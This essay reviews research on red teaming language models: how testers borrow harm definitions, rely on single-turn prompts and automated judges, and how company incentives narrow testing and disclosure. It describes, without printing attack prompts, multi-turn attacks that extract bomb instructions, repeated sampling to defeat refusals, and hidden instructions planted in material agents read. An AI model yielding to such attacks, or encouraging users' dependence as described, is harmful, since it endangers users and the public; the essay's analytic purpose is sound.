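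*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes an early exercise at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, in which researchers paid 324 American crowdworkers to "make the AI behave badly". After each message, the worker saw two possible replies and chose the more harmful one. The researchers left "harmful" undefined because they considered it complex and subjective, so each worker relied on their own idea of harm.

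The design of the exercise still limited which ideas of harm it could test. Workers were paid to play a part, and most conversations lasted one to four turns, so nobody had time to grow attached to the assistant. About 50 workers produced roughly 80 per cent of the attacks. Anthropic then published all 38,961 attacks for other researchers to use, so a few dozen people's ideas of harm could influence tests they knew nothing about.

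### Red teaming as a search

Twenty of the 22 participants in the study by Alvarado Garcia and colleagues treated red teaming as a search through all the prompts a person could type. One called it "a very hard exploration problem", since nobody can try every combination of text. They wanted efficient ways to find prompts that work, and they judged a method by its attack success rate and by how many different kinds of prompt it covered. Variety mattered because a method can easily produce many successful prompts that differ by only a few words.

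The other two participants treated red teaming as detecting bad content. One looked for replies in which a chatbot contradicted itself, and the other looked for hate speech that users had tricked a chatbot into producing. In this approach, testers first decide which content counts as bad, then measure how accurately a method finds it.

Alvarado Garcia and colleagues attribute the two approaches to participants' training. Search is a familiar idea in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error, while detection is a standard task in language processing. But the expertise participants described doesn't fit this explanation neatly. Twenty took the search approach, although only four mentioned machine learning or reinforcement learning and 14 mentioned language models or language processing. Search seems to have become the usual way to think about red teaming, regardless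 of training.

Treating red teaming as a search is compatible with different views of harm. A program could search for prompts that lead a chatbot to encourage dependence, if it could detect such replies. But a researcher who concentrates on finding prompts still needs a definition of success, and it is easiest to adopt an existing one. One participant thought good definitions of new harm categories could guide the search, which suggests that the obstacle was partly a lack of definitions.

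### Borrowed definitions of harm

Ten participants reused existing datasets, and usually kept their harm categories as well as their prompts. Some who made their own datasets also borrowed from existing work. One drew on BeaverTails, a public dataset of malicious questions that a model should refuse, sorted into 14 harm categories. Two participants took harmful instructions from AdvBench. Another used an older program for detecting offensive dialogue, and acknowledged that the project had an "inherited definition of toxicity".

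Alvarado Garcia and colleagues found that participants rarely questioned definitions they had borrowed. One considered a dataset representative because it contained examples from every category in a published list of language-model risks. This reasoning depends on the list being complete. If the list leaves out emotional dependence, so will the dataset, however many prompts it contains. Even within the listed categories, a dataset can be less varied than it looks. The participant who used BeaverTails found more than 100 labelled harmful actions, but most were rewordings of the same action.

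In one exception, a participant removed 100 copyright prompts from HarmBench because he disagreed with how its makers had labelled them. He corrected what belonged in an existing category but did not add a new kind of harm.

Another participant explained why most of the prompts in a sample asked for illegal suggestions: "I think this is most important and most straightforward". The sample also contained some questions about fake celebrity news, which the participant considered less severe. Ranking illegal activity as most important is largely a value judgement, though it depends partly on beliefs about the damage that fake news does. The second reason concerns measurement, because testers can more easily agree that a reply explains how to commit a crime than that it misleads the public. Neither reason requires a mistaken belief about how people come to harm. The participant also said that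 few datasets were available at the time.

Even illegality can be hard to judge. A researcher working abroad couldn't decide whether prompts about smoking cannabis were harmful, because the law in his home country differed from the law where he worked. Two others were unsure whether a chatbot that supplied the lyrics of an Ed Sheeran song had violated copyright.

Testers who start from scratch make these choices themselves. One participant's team collected stigmas by asking people and reading papers, then kept those that seemed reasonable to the team and to people living in the United States. Another defined 22 categories before testing. A third collected real conversations, then sorted them into six types of risk. Sorting afterwards makes testers more likely to notice an unexpected harm, but two testers may sort the same conversation differently.

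A poor list of harms can also make a model look more dangerous than it is. Chu and colleagues wrote 160 supposedly harmful prompts based on the usage policies of large AI companies, including one that asked for tips on using adult dating apps. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) checked the ten prompts about political activities against OpenAI's policy. They found that complying would clearly break the policy for only one prompt, while seven were borderline and two were clearly acceptable. Chu and colleagues had reported attack success rates above 80 per cent in this category for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and presented them as a failure to enforce the policy.

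### One prompt and one reply

Nineteen of the 22 participants tested single turns. Public tests of AI safety show a similar pattern. In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks, the standard tests researchers use to compare models. They found that 68 per cent used isolated single turns and 81 per cent tested only for known risks defined in advance. They classified the benchmarks by hand and describe the counts as indicative.

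A tester may choose a single-turn test without believing that harm happens in single replies. Several participants told Alvarado Garcia and colleagues that conversations mattered, and one explained that a chatbot may be hard to break on the first turn and much easier to break later. But single-turn tests are simpler and cheaper to run, and a tester who reuses a single-turn dataset gets the format along with the prompts.

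In some cases, though, the idea of harm did determine the format. Both participants who treated red teaming as detection worked on multi-turn conversations, compared with one of the 20 who treated it as a search. These numbers are small, but one case has an obvious explanation. A chatbot has to say at least two things before it can contradict itself, so a tester looking for contradictions has good reason to examine the whole conversation.

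The other multi-turn participant found that a model may refuse a direct request for bomb-making instructions but provide them after a conversation in which the user hides the purpose. This test covers more of the conversation than a single-turn test. But the user is still an attacker, and the harm is still a dangerous reply at the end.

### Who decides that an attack worked

A tester with thousands of replies can't read them all, and one participant had helped run a competition that produced more than two million chats. Most testers therefore leave the scoring to an automated judge, often a language model. The attack success rate then depends on what the judge's makers told it to look for or trained it to recognise.

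One participant used three automated judges because he didn't fully trust any of them. The first checked for harmful words. The second, StrongREJECT, used a language model and could give the same prompt different scores. He built the third himself. Using several judges can reduce the effect of each one's random errors, but it won't help detect a harm that none of them checks for.

Chouldechova and colleagues use a short formula to show how a judge's errors affect the result. Let *a* be the true share of attacks that produce a harmful reply. Let *t* be the share of harmful replies that the judge correctly flags, and *f* the share of harmless replies that it wrongly flags. The average measured attack success rate is then:

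measured rate = *t* × *a* + *f* × (1 − *a*)

In their example, attacks succeed half the time against each of two models, and the judge is 80 per cent accurate on both. Yet the measured success rates are 60 per cent and 46 per cent, so the second model looks safer although it is not. The judge produces these rates if it flags 90 per cent of the first model's harmful replies and 30 per cent of its harmless ones, but only 76 per cent and 16 per cent of the second model's.

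The formula also shows what happens when a judge checks for the wrong harm. Suppose testers want to know how often a chatbot encourages dependence, but use a judge that checks only for dangerous instructions. It might mistakenly flag 2 per cent of the replies that encourage dependence and 2 per cent of those that don't. Since *t* and *f* are equal, the measured rate is 2 per cent however many replies encourage dependence.

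In most studies of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get a model past its safeguards, researchers define safety as refusing harmful requests. This makes responses fairly easy to judge, but the definition doesn't work when a user has asked for nothing harmful. It can also exaggerate danger. One participant told Alvarado Garcia and colleagues that a model may answer a question about bombs with inaccurate or fictional instructions that pose no real risk, and testers have to decide whether that counts.

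Eight participants had people do at least some of the scoring, and most participants had no particular criteria for choosing them. None of the 22 had worked with experts outside computer science on red teaming, although one had worked with biologists on drug discovery. Another saw a need for such experts, saying that judging instructions for making poison gas takes a professional and that scholars in the humanities and social sciences were more sensitive to certain ideas than computer scientists. In companies, outside experts may also have to work within limits that managers set.

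### A worked example

In a hypothetical example, a company tests its chatbot with 1,000 single-turn prompts, all of them malicious requests. Ten get a harmful reply, so the attack success rate is 1 per cent, and the company releases the chatbot. Users then have a million conversations with it each week. Of these, 0.1 per cent include a malicious request, and another 2 per cent are long conversations with people who have become dependent on the chatbot. In 5 per cent of these long conversations, the chatbot does something harmful, such as encouraging the user to avoid friends.

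| | Malicious requests | Long, dependent conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations per week | 1,000 | 20,000 |
| Share that go wrong | 1% | 5% |
| Failures per week | 10 | 1,000 |

The chatbot fails 1,010 times a week, but only ten of those failures, about 1 per cent, are the kind the company tested for. Halving the attack success rate would prevent five failures a week. The company could prevent 200 by reducing the failure rate in dependent conversations from 5 to 4 per cent, but it has never measured that rate.

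This comparison counts failures but ignores how severe they are. If a successful malicious request does 100 times as much damage on average as a failure in a dependent conversation, the two kinds of failure do equal damage overall. A company that worries about biological weapons could reasonably think the ratio of damage is much higher, and would then be right to test for malicious requests first. To know this, it would still need a rough estimate of how often dependent conversations fail.

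The example also assumes that real attackers try only once. Chouldechova and colleagues calculate that if one attempt has a 1 per cent chance of success, at least one of 392 independent attempts will succeed about 98 per cent of the time. If all 1,000 malicious users made 392 attempts, around 980 would succeed, almost as many as the failures in dependent conversations. A single-turn attack success rate can therefore underestimate even the danger it is meant to measure.

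Yu and colleagues recommend a similar calculation for real tests. Testers would multiply the share of requests that a model fails to refuse by how often people make such requests, which they could estimate from records of real conversations. In a trial benchmark on adolescent mental health, the researchers also estimated how many American teenagers use chatbots for advice. They concluded that ChatGPT replies with too little empathy or understanding in about 100,000 of these teenagers' interactions about self-injury each month. They had to assume how often each teenager asks for advice, and they did not measure whether poor replies led to injuries. The estimate still gives a developer some idea of how many people a failure might affect, which an attack success rate can't do.

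### Do shared datasets make results comparable?

Teams have good reason to reuse old datasets, even those with narrow categories, because using the same data allows a fair comparison with earlier papers. One interview participant chose a dataset for this reason. If every team wrote its own prompts, a lower attack success rate might mean only that one team's prompts were easier to refuse.

But using the same prompts isn't enough to make a comparison fair. Chouldechova and colleagues show this with a study by Huang and colleagues, which reported success rates of 89 per cent for one jailbreak method and 31 per cent for another. For the first method, the researchers generated 392 replies to each prompt, used a scoring program to pick the most promising one and counted a success if the judge found that reply harmful. For the second, they generated only one reply per prompt. Chouldechova and colleagues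 compare this to a medical trial that reports survival after two years for one treatment and after three years for the other.

They then tested how often repeated asking would succeed without any jailbreak. They sent 160 plain prompts to Llama 2, an older Meta model, and collected 50 replies to each at a setting that increased their randomness. For 83 per cent of the prompts, at least one reply counted as a success. The best specialised jailbreak in an earlier comparison had scored 88 per cent on that model. The two studies used different judges, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but the elaborate method may have had only a small advantage over asking repeatedly.

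To compare two models fairly, testers need to apply the same definition of success and allow the same number of attempts, and their judge must make the same kinds of error equally often on both. Testers who meet these conditions can learn which model better resists the attacks in a shared dataset, but they won't learn about harms that the dataset leaves out. For example, two models could have the same score on AdvBench and treat lonely users very differently.

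Researchers need shared tests to compare their results, and they could share a test for emotional dependence just as they share AdvBench. But the first team to use a new test has no earlier scores to compare with its own. For that reason alone, researchers who think the old categories are too narrow may keep using them.

### Longer conversations and agents

Testing has changed since some of these interviews. One participant said red teaming of language models was about a year and a half old, counting from ChatGPT's launch in late 2022, so that interview probably took place around 2024. By September 2026, Anthropic was using single-turn tests, multi-turn tests and tests of agents (AI systems that carry out tasks with software tools), and its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports results for all three.

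For the multi-turn tests, the company's policy experts describe a user's personality, aims and tactics, and another Claude model plays that user. In the child safety tests, the model without a system prompt (a developer's standing instructions to the model) responded harmlessly to 99.9 per cent of harmful single-turn requests, but it behaved appropriately throughout only 84 per cent of multi-turn conversations. On claude.ai, where the system prompt includes safety instructions, both figures were about 100 per cent. Some difference is to be expected because a long conversation gives a model more chances to fail, but a company that had run only the single-turn test would have seen almost no problem.

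In the multi-turn tests, a simulated user tries to steer the model gradually towards a harmful outcome. These tests still assume an attacker, as earlier red teaming did, but one with more time. Many of the agent tests also involve attackers. Some measure whether an agent will help with a malicious task, while others measure whether it will follow hostile instructions that someone has hidden in material it reads. Anthropic also tests for harm that doesn't involve an attacker. Some of these tests cover suicide, self-harm and disordered eating, where the user is the person at risk, and others look for harmful actions that a model takes on its own initiative.

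OpenAI has also widened its tests, adding evaluations for emotional reliance and mental health in October 2025. In its September 2026 safety overview of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI went beyond explicit requests and reported improvements in severe scenarios where the danger comes from the broader context.

Public benchmarks have changed less evenly. *Boiling the Frog* (2026), which classifies safety benchmarks, still describes tests of individual replies as the most mature kind. According to *MultiBreak* (2026), existing multi-turn benchmarks are either small extensions of single-turn datasets or synthetic collections with limited coverage. A researcher who expands an old prompt into a conversation will usually keep its harm category, so the new test may be longer without covering any new harm. In *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, Salmani and Lewis (2026) extended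 conversations to more than 100 turns and found that safe replies became far less common. But they too simulated a persistent attacker.

Agent benchmarks also differ in whether they assume an attacker. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) describes two. AgentHarm contains 110 basic tasks in categories such as fraud and cybercrime, and measures whether an agent carries out openly harmful requests. Agent-SafetyBench has 2,000 test cases and includes mistakes an agent could make while helping a user with good intentions, such as using a tool with incomplete information or overlooking an implicit risk. None of the 16 agents tested on Agent-SafetyBench scored above 60 per cent for safety. The security view remains common in industry, though. *Securing the AI Agent* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), from the Chinese technology company Tencent, organises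 its whole red-teaming framework around an agent's "attack surface".

Testers can also start from a product's ordinary use and ask what could go wrong. *SafeTutors* (2026) does this for AI tutors, and one of its categories is harm to the teaching relationship. The rate of this harm ranged from 6 to 29 per cent in single-turn tests and from 50 to 96 per cent in conversations of several turns. But the average rate of informational harm fell from about 61 per cent in single turns to 12 per cent in conversations, so a tester who ran only the conversations would have underestimated it.

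## Is it belief, or is it incentives, that narrows testing?

Engineers often know about harms that they don't test for. In interviews, they and their companies' ethics staff describe fixed launch dates, managers who don't want bad news, and harms that nobody knows how to measure. Such constraints could keep testing narrow even if everyone understood how AI hurts people. These constraints explain some gaps better than belief does, but no study has compared the two explanations directly.

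### Knowing about a harm without the power to act

Widder, Zhen and colleagues (2023), in *It's about power*, asked software engineers whether they had ever had ethical concerns about a system they were asked to work on. The researchers left "ethical" undefined, received 115 responses and interviewed 21 respondents. Seventeen engineers raised military uses, mostly because the software might help injure or kill people. But 14 raised privacy, 13 advertising and 11 surveillance, and a few mentioned job losses, inequality or damage to the environment. These engineers, at least, did not think harm had to be physical. The survey can't show how common such concerns are, because engineers who had none had little reason to respond. It also covered software of all kinds, not only AI.

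Two of the interviews suggest that when engineers recognise a harm, whether they can raise it depends largely on what fixing it would cost their employer. One engineer raised a problem with simulations of construction cranes. Colleagues were already nervous after several well-known crane accidents, so they investigated and found a data entry error. Another engineer, who worked on fraud prevention at a payday lender, objected to the lending itself but said this was "not really a concern you can raise" because resolving it would have meant closing the business.

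According to IT Brew's *What to do when faced with a moral dilemma as a developer* (2026), more than half of the 421 developers in a 2024 survey had regretted the social impact of a project at their current company. Their regret is limited evidence that they knew about the harm beforehand, since people can regret harm they did not foresee.

Companies also employ people whose job is to anticipate harms. Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer (2024), in *Minimum Viable Ethics*, interviewed 26 people who worked on AI ethics at eight technology companies. One of them, an applied scientist who joined a major product three months before its launch, was told, "It doesn't matter what you find or what you think. Do your best." Participants at different companies said that people inside the company had known about some of the generative AI problems that dominated the news after a release, but nobody had made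 fixing them a priority. A narrow folk theory can't explain those cases, because somebody had already found the harm.

Participants said the law was the best way to get a product team to act. One said that a single lawyer who called something a legal requirement could overrule any number of unhappy executives. A product manager who worked on fairness said that if a problem carried no legal risk in the near or medium term, and fixing it would clearly hurt the product, there was "virtually no way to get that work on the road today".

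*Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) reports similar accounts from 25 interviews, most with people in ethics roles. Product managers controlled the time and money for any extra work, and their success depended on launching products and improving a few company-wide measures, such as revenue or monthly users. One intern had to look for proof that the company would lose more money by leaving a harmful feature alone than by restraining it, but he never saw evidence that strong. He also had three bosses in three months because the company kept reorganising its teams.

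These obstacles don't all affect testing equally. Ahlawat and colleagues found that ethics staff had much more control over measuring a problem than over fixing it, since measurement alone doesn't delay anything. Incentives might therefore matter most at the release decision, when managers choose what to do about a result. But they can also affect testing before then. One participant had no proper access to a product, so they had to write software that collected its outputs from outside. A company may also prefer not to run a test if a bad result would prove that it knew about the danger.

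These interviews may understate the role of belief, because most of the people interviewed had little say over what their companies tested or fixed. Ethics staff told Ahlawat and colleagues that many product leaders saw the staff's concerns as hypothetical and unconnected to what products actually did. If this is accurate, the people with the narrowest beliefs may control the budget. But the description is second-hand and comes from people whom those leaders had often overruled.

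Ali and colleagues interviewed one such leader, a director at a large technology company. He said that he had never needed to consult its fairness team, and that in a well-managed company "issues like that rarely surface". Academics had publicly criticised the company several times for racial bias in its algorithms. We can't tell from an interview whether the director believed what he said or was defending his employer to a stranger.

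### Red teaming as the last step

Ren, Cheon and Li (2025), in *Organization Matters*, give the closest view of how employers limit red teaming itself. They interviewed 17 people in China who red-teamed generative AI or were closely involved in that work. The first two interviews helped refine the questions, and the other 15 people took part in the main study. Of these 15, six worked inside technology companies, five at universities, and the rest for independent red-teaming firms or on government projects. More than half had less than a year's experience.

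Red teaming often began only after developers had built the software, and four participants said it could come just before release. By then, a serious finding may mean an expensive redesign. One participant recalled that on the fifth day of a test, his boss hinted that the red team should let the blue team win to "avoid a lot of potential trouble later on". The blue team defends the system and repairs its weaknesses. In another test, the red team broke into a weather prediction system and paused the sensors connected to it. Managers were furious and ordered the team to stop.

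Both teams were playing attackers, as one would expect of testers who think harm needs an attacker, yet their managers didn't want the results. That folk theory might explain why nobody tests for emotional dependence, but not why a company stops a successful simulated break-in.

The red teams also had little power within their organisations. On one government project, six junior red teamers faced 17 senior engineers on the blue team. Another red team consisted of four part-time interns. In these conditions, a junior tester who thinks of an unusual harm has little chance of getting anyone to spend money on it.

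In some organisations, staff tested what was on an official list. A risk management specialist testing a government chatbot received four to five thousand sensitive terms compiled by government agencies and firms that monitor public opinion. He wrote prompts to see whether the chatbot would produce any of them. At a social media company, four people divided up a keyword list for a system that writes comments under users' posts. One said the team's discussions covered only the assigned keywords and had no broader goal.

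Belief still plays a part in this process. Whoever compiled the list of forbidden terms treated harm as the appearance of one of those terms, and testers have to work with that idea whether or not they share it.

An engineer at an e-commerce company said that safety violations were common in the industry, so regulators were unlikely to single out one firm, and that being the safest would make the product worse for customers. The company would avoid being the least compliant, but "we'll aim to be the second least". The engineer was weighing penalties and competitors, and could do so while knowing exactly who might get hurt.

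Ren and colleagues also found that participants gave vague and inconsistent answers when asked whom they were trying to protect, which looks more like a folk theory. One said teenagers whose mental state AI might affect, another said people who easily believe others, and a third said only the company's own customers. Few had used any research on users. Ren and colleagues plausibly blame the way organisations separate red teamers from users, but the participants' ideas about who gets hurt are still unchecked guesses.

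A product manager at a company that makes educational software for children wanted red teamers to look for misleading content because the users were so young. His colleagues didn't normally call such content "harmful", only "not good". His broader idea of harm seems to have widened the test plan without any new rule or reward.

Each of these stories comes from one person, and junior testers may blame managers for weak tests that had other causes. The researchers also set out to study organisations, so they asked questions that made answers about bosses and procedures more likely. The Finnish studies had a similar weakness that favoured belief over incentives, because their researchers looked for developers' ideas about ethics and found narrow ones. China's controls on online speech probably also make keyword lists more common there than elsewhere.

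### Reporting that developers gave up

Researchers can test the incentive explanation on harms that companies once measured and then stopped reporting, because the companies must have known about those harms and evidently had a way to measure them.

*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) examined 186 reports that developers published when they released a model, and 248 later sources, most by third parties. It scored the reporting on seven subjects, including bias, privacy, environmental impact and the working conditions of people who label data or moderate content. Scores ranged from 0, for no evaluation of the subject, to 3, for enough detail to understand what the evaluators did. Developers averaged 0.77 and third parties 2.64.

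That gap exaggerates how much more thorough outsiders are. The researchers searched for outside evaluations subject by subject, so they found studies that already dealt with each subject, while a developer's release report got a zero for every subject it left out. The scores also measure how fully a source reports an evaluation, so a poor test can score well if it is described in detail.

The decline in environmental reporting over time is more revealing. Both models released in the last quarter of 2021 got full marks. The four released in the third quarter of 2022 averaged 2.25, and the 11 released in the third quarter of 2025 averaged 0.18. The early samples are tiny and the mix of companies varied by quarter, but Reuel and colleagues also found that reporting declined within individual companies.

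One of ten interviewees from organisations that develop models explained the decline by saying that the environment had become "a touchy subject" and companies left it out to avoid looking bad. Another said that evaluations often go ahead only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us". It seems unlikely that energy use was left out because new staff wrote the later reports and never thought of it, given how much public argument there has been about data centres.

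Sensitive content, such as hate speech, received the most consistent coverage. A team that thinks of harm as forbidden content would test for it first. So would a company that fears embarrassing headlines, which is how one interviewee explained the attention to toxic output. Another said that people knew more about measuring sensitive content than about measuring the other subjects. The result fits all three explanations equally well, so it isn't evidence for one over the others.

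Other gaps seem to come from a lack of methods. Reuel and colleagues put privacy and the working conditions of labellers and moderators in this group. Only 8 per cent of developers' reports covered those workers. Outsiders rarely covered them either, because the developer usually holds the relevant information. One interviewee described designing new evaluation frameworks as "incredibly time consuming". Extra money would eventually help, but it wouldn't produce a good test before the next launch.

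Interviewees disagreed about why bias gets less testing. One said their company played bias down because of the political climate. Another said biases depend so much on context that "there are no evals for them". This person may have meant that no evaluation was good enough, since Reuel and colleagues found many outside evaluations of bias, and some developers had reported their own in detail a few years earlier. If an engineer thinks nobody can test for bias, that belief about methods is mistaken, but it suits a company that would rather avoid the subject.

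All of this concerns what companies publish, not what they test. A developer might measure its energy use every month and keep the figures private. The incentive interviewees described most clearly was to keep quiet, which could lower the reporting scores without changing any tests.

### What companies tell investors

Companies registered with the US Securities and Exchange Commission must tell investors about material risks, those a reasonable investor would probably consider important. In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) compared these statements with recorded AI incidents. They collected 9,001 incidents and 18,229 filings from 328 companies, and used language models to sort both into the same 24 types of risk. For 1,901 incidents, they had one filing from before the incident and another from after.

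In November 2024, Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die, and changes to Google's search engine cut traffic to independent Turkish news sites by 60 to 80 per cent. Google's parent company, Alphabet, had disclosed in its filings the type of risk that covered the chatbot incident, but not the type that covered the harm to the Turkish press.

This was typical. The filings disclosed in advance the risk types of 67 per cent of system failures, which cover errors, breakdowns and attacks on a system, but only 2 per cent of social system harms, which include damage to the supply of reliable information, to democratic processes and to the distribution of power. The gap was still 52 percentage points among the 13 companies that had both kinds of incident, so it wasn't simply due to different companies having different kinds.

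The legal standard is enough to explain why the companies' filings treat harm as a technical fault, whether or not the companies believe it is one. A system failure can lead to a recall or a lawsuit, while a newspaper that loses readers after a change to a search engine usually has no claim against anyone. The filings could look the same even if every engineer at Alphabet worried about the Turkish press.

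The study therefore shows that an incentive can produce a list of risks that looks like a folk theory, but not that the same thing happens when engineers choose tests. A company can warn investors about a risk it has never tested for, or test carefully for one it never mentions. Tesla had already disclosed the relevant type of risk for 93 per cent of its incidents, but that figure doesn't measure how well it had tested its cars.

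Before 2024, filings failed to disclose the risk type for 85 per cent of representational harms, which here means discrimination or toxic content that affects a group of people or society. Since then, the figure has been 3 per cent. For social system harms, it fell only from 99 to 96 per cent. Allmendinger and colleagues suggest that companies include a harm in their filings when somebody can make them pay for it, as a person who suffers discrimination sometimes can.

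The timing fits that idea, because new European rules for large online platforms and for AI took effect in 2023 and 2024. But ChatGPT had appeared in late 2022 and given executives a vivid picture of what a chatbot might say, so their beliefs could have changed at the same time as their legal position. The researchers can't separate the effects of these events. They found that companies began to disclose many types of risk together after ChatGPT's release, which suggests a common cause rather than one law.

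Money doesn't fully explain the filings, either. Amazon had disclosed the relevant type of risk before only eight of 150 incidents, and Apple before 12 of 72, even though these incidents often involved injured workers or products that failed their users. One explanation is that a single incident is too small to matter to investors in such a large company. The study also leaves out privately held developers such as OpenAI, which was linked to more incidents than any registered company except Alphabet.

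### What would separate the explanations

Suppose a testing team gets more money, more time and permission to test whatever it likes. If incentives were holding it back, it should start testing for harms its members already knew about. If beliefs were holding it back, it should spend the money on more tests of the familiar kind, and the gaps should persist.

This works only if the money comes without instructions. If a regulator orders a company to test for emotional dependence, the company will probably do so whatever its engineers believe. Its compliance would show that incentives can close a gap in testing, but not whether the engineers had thought of the harm beforehand.

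The belief and incentive explanations predict different results, so an experiment could compare them by giving comparable teams different kinds of help. Some teams would receive only time, money and permission. Others would receive a briefing on recorded interaction harms, or a ready-made test for one of them.

| What the team receives | If belief is the main limit | If incentives are the main limit | If missing methods are the main limit |
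|---|---|---|---|
| Time, money and permission | More tests of familiar harms | Tests for harms the team already knew about | Attempts without a usable score |
| A briefing on other harms | A wider test plan | Little change | A wider plan that the team can't carry out |
| A ready-made test | Little interest | Little use unless someone rewards it | Quick adoption |

Real teams would probably show a mixture of belief and incentives, so some may need the briefing and others the money. In *Responsible AI Practices*, Ruster reviews earlier research and lists a belief that technology is neutral and a lack of power to act among four common barriers to responsible AI.

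Nobody seems to have run such an experiment, but universities offer a rough comparison, since academics don't have a product to launch. If commercial pressure were the only limit, their tests should be much broader. They are broader in one respect, because outside evaluators, many of them academics, have studied bias and unequal performance in detail while developers said little. Yet most of the red teamers whom Alvarado Garcia and colleagues interviewed were PhD students, and they mostly tested single prompts rather than whole conversations, often with inherited datasets.

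This counts against a purely commercial explanation, but it doesn't establish that belief was responsible, because academics have incentives too, such as the need to publish.

In *Power and Play*, Widder, Dabbish and colleagues (2024) tried something closer to giving people permission. They asked three corporate teams and a group of activists, 16 people in all, to play a card game called *What Could Go Wrong?* Players combine a technology (such as autonomous food delivery) with a type of user (such as a blind user) or an unexpected event (such as a plague of locusts), then discuss the harm that might follow. The researchers then interviewed all but one of the players about how these conversations differed from those they had at work.

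Company employees said the game let them talk more freely and broadly. At work, they kept to what was in "scope", which depended on deadlines, who was in the room and whether anyone could offer a technical solution. One participant had been told she was too negative, so she saved her objections for the things she cared about most. Another described colleagues raising the climate impact of language models at large meetings without effect.

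The game suggests that these employees had wider ideas of harm than they usually expressed, as the incentive explanation predicts. But the cards supplied some of the ideas, and several players worked on ethics or had trained in the social sciences. Engineers without that background or the cards might have thought of far fewer harms. Players could also discuss a harm without spending any of the budget that a test would require.

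### When a rewarded test comes to define harm

Even a good experiment would only show which limit mattered most at that moment. Over several years, rewards can change what people believe. Ethics staff told Ali and colleagues that when they showed engineers software that measures how well a model works for different groups of people, the engineers asked, "What's the threshold? Is it 80%? 85%?" The question is sensible for people whose work is judged by targets, but often it had no clear answer, because there was no settled legal or ethical standard for how equal the results must be.

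Suppose the company picks 85 per cent anyway. Engineers get credit for reaching it, and managers describe models that reach it as fair. The target began as a practical compromise, but an engineer who joins two years later learns the folk theory that fairness means a score of 85 per cent. By then, the company no longer needs to discourage questions about other kinds of unfairness, because fewer people think of them.

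There are signs that a company's incentives shape what its staff believe about harm. Some of the ethics staff whom Ahlawat and colleagues interviewed deliberately presented their work as a way to improve the product, because product teams would listen to that. Others sincerely equated ethics with accuracy or with a consistent experience for each user. Someone with that view will have trouble seeing the harm in a chatbot that a lonely user loves. However, the interviews can't show that the company's rewards produced the belief. People who already thought this way may have been more likely to get and keep these jobs.

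Company tools can have a similar effect. A participant in the card game study said that her company's internal tools focused on fairly narrow questions, such as whether a system used protected demographic information, and less on effects on society. She also mentioned a preference for harms that engineers can measure. One participant said that some engineers think ethical issues through carefully, while others sometimes dismiss a problem as "an edge case, that's never going to happen". Those engineers could check how often the problem occurs, but under time pressure they treat the belief as a reason not to check, so it persists untested.

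Beliefs also shape incentives, because somebody has to decide what to reward. The officials and firms behind the Chinese keyword lists had an idea of what makes a chatbot dangerous, and testers then had to follow it. Investors' ideas about how AI can damage a company help determine which risks count as material. A product leader who thinks of harm as an attack will probably pay for security tests, and that leader's engineers will respond to the budget even if they disagree.

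Once beliefs and incentives have become mixed in this way, changing the incentives may only partly close a gap in testing. For example, a company that has rewarded low attack success rates for years might start to reward low rates of emotional dependence. Its testers might then write a thousand single prompts in which a user asks the chatbot to be their only friend, and find that it politely declines every time. They would be testing for the right harm, but they would still be looking for it in a forbidden request.

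## Do the risks developers attend to match the harms that happen?

The risks developers attend to only partly match the harms that happen. When developers describe the risks of their models, they write mostly about bias and technical failure, which together account for about half of recorded AI incidents. They write far less about fraud and other deliberate misuse, which account for more than a fifth. Some researchers also argue that safety tests neglect the harms that arise when people use AI systems. They are probably right, but the best-known figures for this gap are weaker evidence than they seem.

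### How a gap analysis works

Researchers start with two lists, such as the risks developers mention and the incidents journalists have reported. They choose a taxonomy, sort both lists into its categories and compare each category's share of the two lists. If fraud makes up a much larger share of the incidents than of the developers' list, developers seem to be giving it too little attention.

The choice of taxonomy can change the result. Google DeepMind's taxonomy has six categories of harm. The MIT AI Risk Repository, a catalogue of risks that researchers have proposed, extends it with a seventh category for failures and limitations of the AI system itself. For *The AI Model Risk Catalog*, Rao and colleagues sorted the same risks reported by developers under both taxonomies. Discrimination and toxic content accounted for 44 per cent of the risks under MIT's taxonomy, but more than 62 per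 cent under DeepMind's. DeepMind's taxonomy has no category for a model that works badly, so many of those risks were placed in the same category as discrimination.

Broad categories can also make a gap look smaller. In their study of company filings, Allmendinger and colleagues sorted incidents into 24 types of risk and found that half belonged to a type the company had never disclosed. The share fell to 42 per cent with seven broad categories, and to 26 per cent when a filing that mentioned any AI harm counted as a match.

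Percentages can also mislead because they have to add up to 100, so writing more about one risk lowers the share of the others. A developer who writes five sentences about bias and one about fraud may have thought about fraud just as hard as someone who writes one sentence about each. Percentages also give every item the same weight. A warehouse robot that burst a can of bear spray and injured workers counts as one incident, and so does a Google image search that showed 11 rows of men before the first female "CEO", a Barbie doll.

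### What developers write in model cards

In July 2024, Rao and colleagues collected 461,181 model cards from Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. Only 64,116 cards had a section on risks, and 96 per cent of those sections were exact copies of another. In 52,983 cases, the developer had not filled in the site's default template. Just 9,668 cards described actual risks.

The researchers used a language model, GPT-4o, to extract 37,401 mentions of risk from these cards and sort them into categories. They compared the results with 967 risks in the MIT repository, which come from 43 earlier frameworks, and with 869 incidents in the AI Incident Database, a public collection based mainly on news reports.

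| Category | Developers' mentions | Researchers' risks | Recorded incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxic content | 44% | – | 27% |
| System failures and limitations | 37% | – | 24% |
| Misinformation | 10% | – | 13% |
| Malicious use | 4% | 17% | 22% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 12% | 8% |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | under 2% | 18% | 4% |
| Overreliance and loss of human agency | under 1% | 7% | 2% |

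The three categories marked with a dash together made up the rest of the researchers' risks, a little under half.

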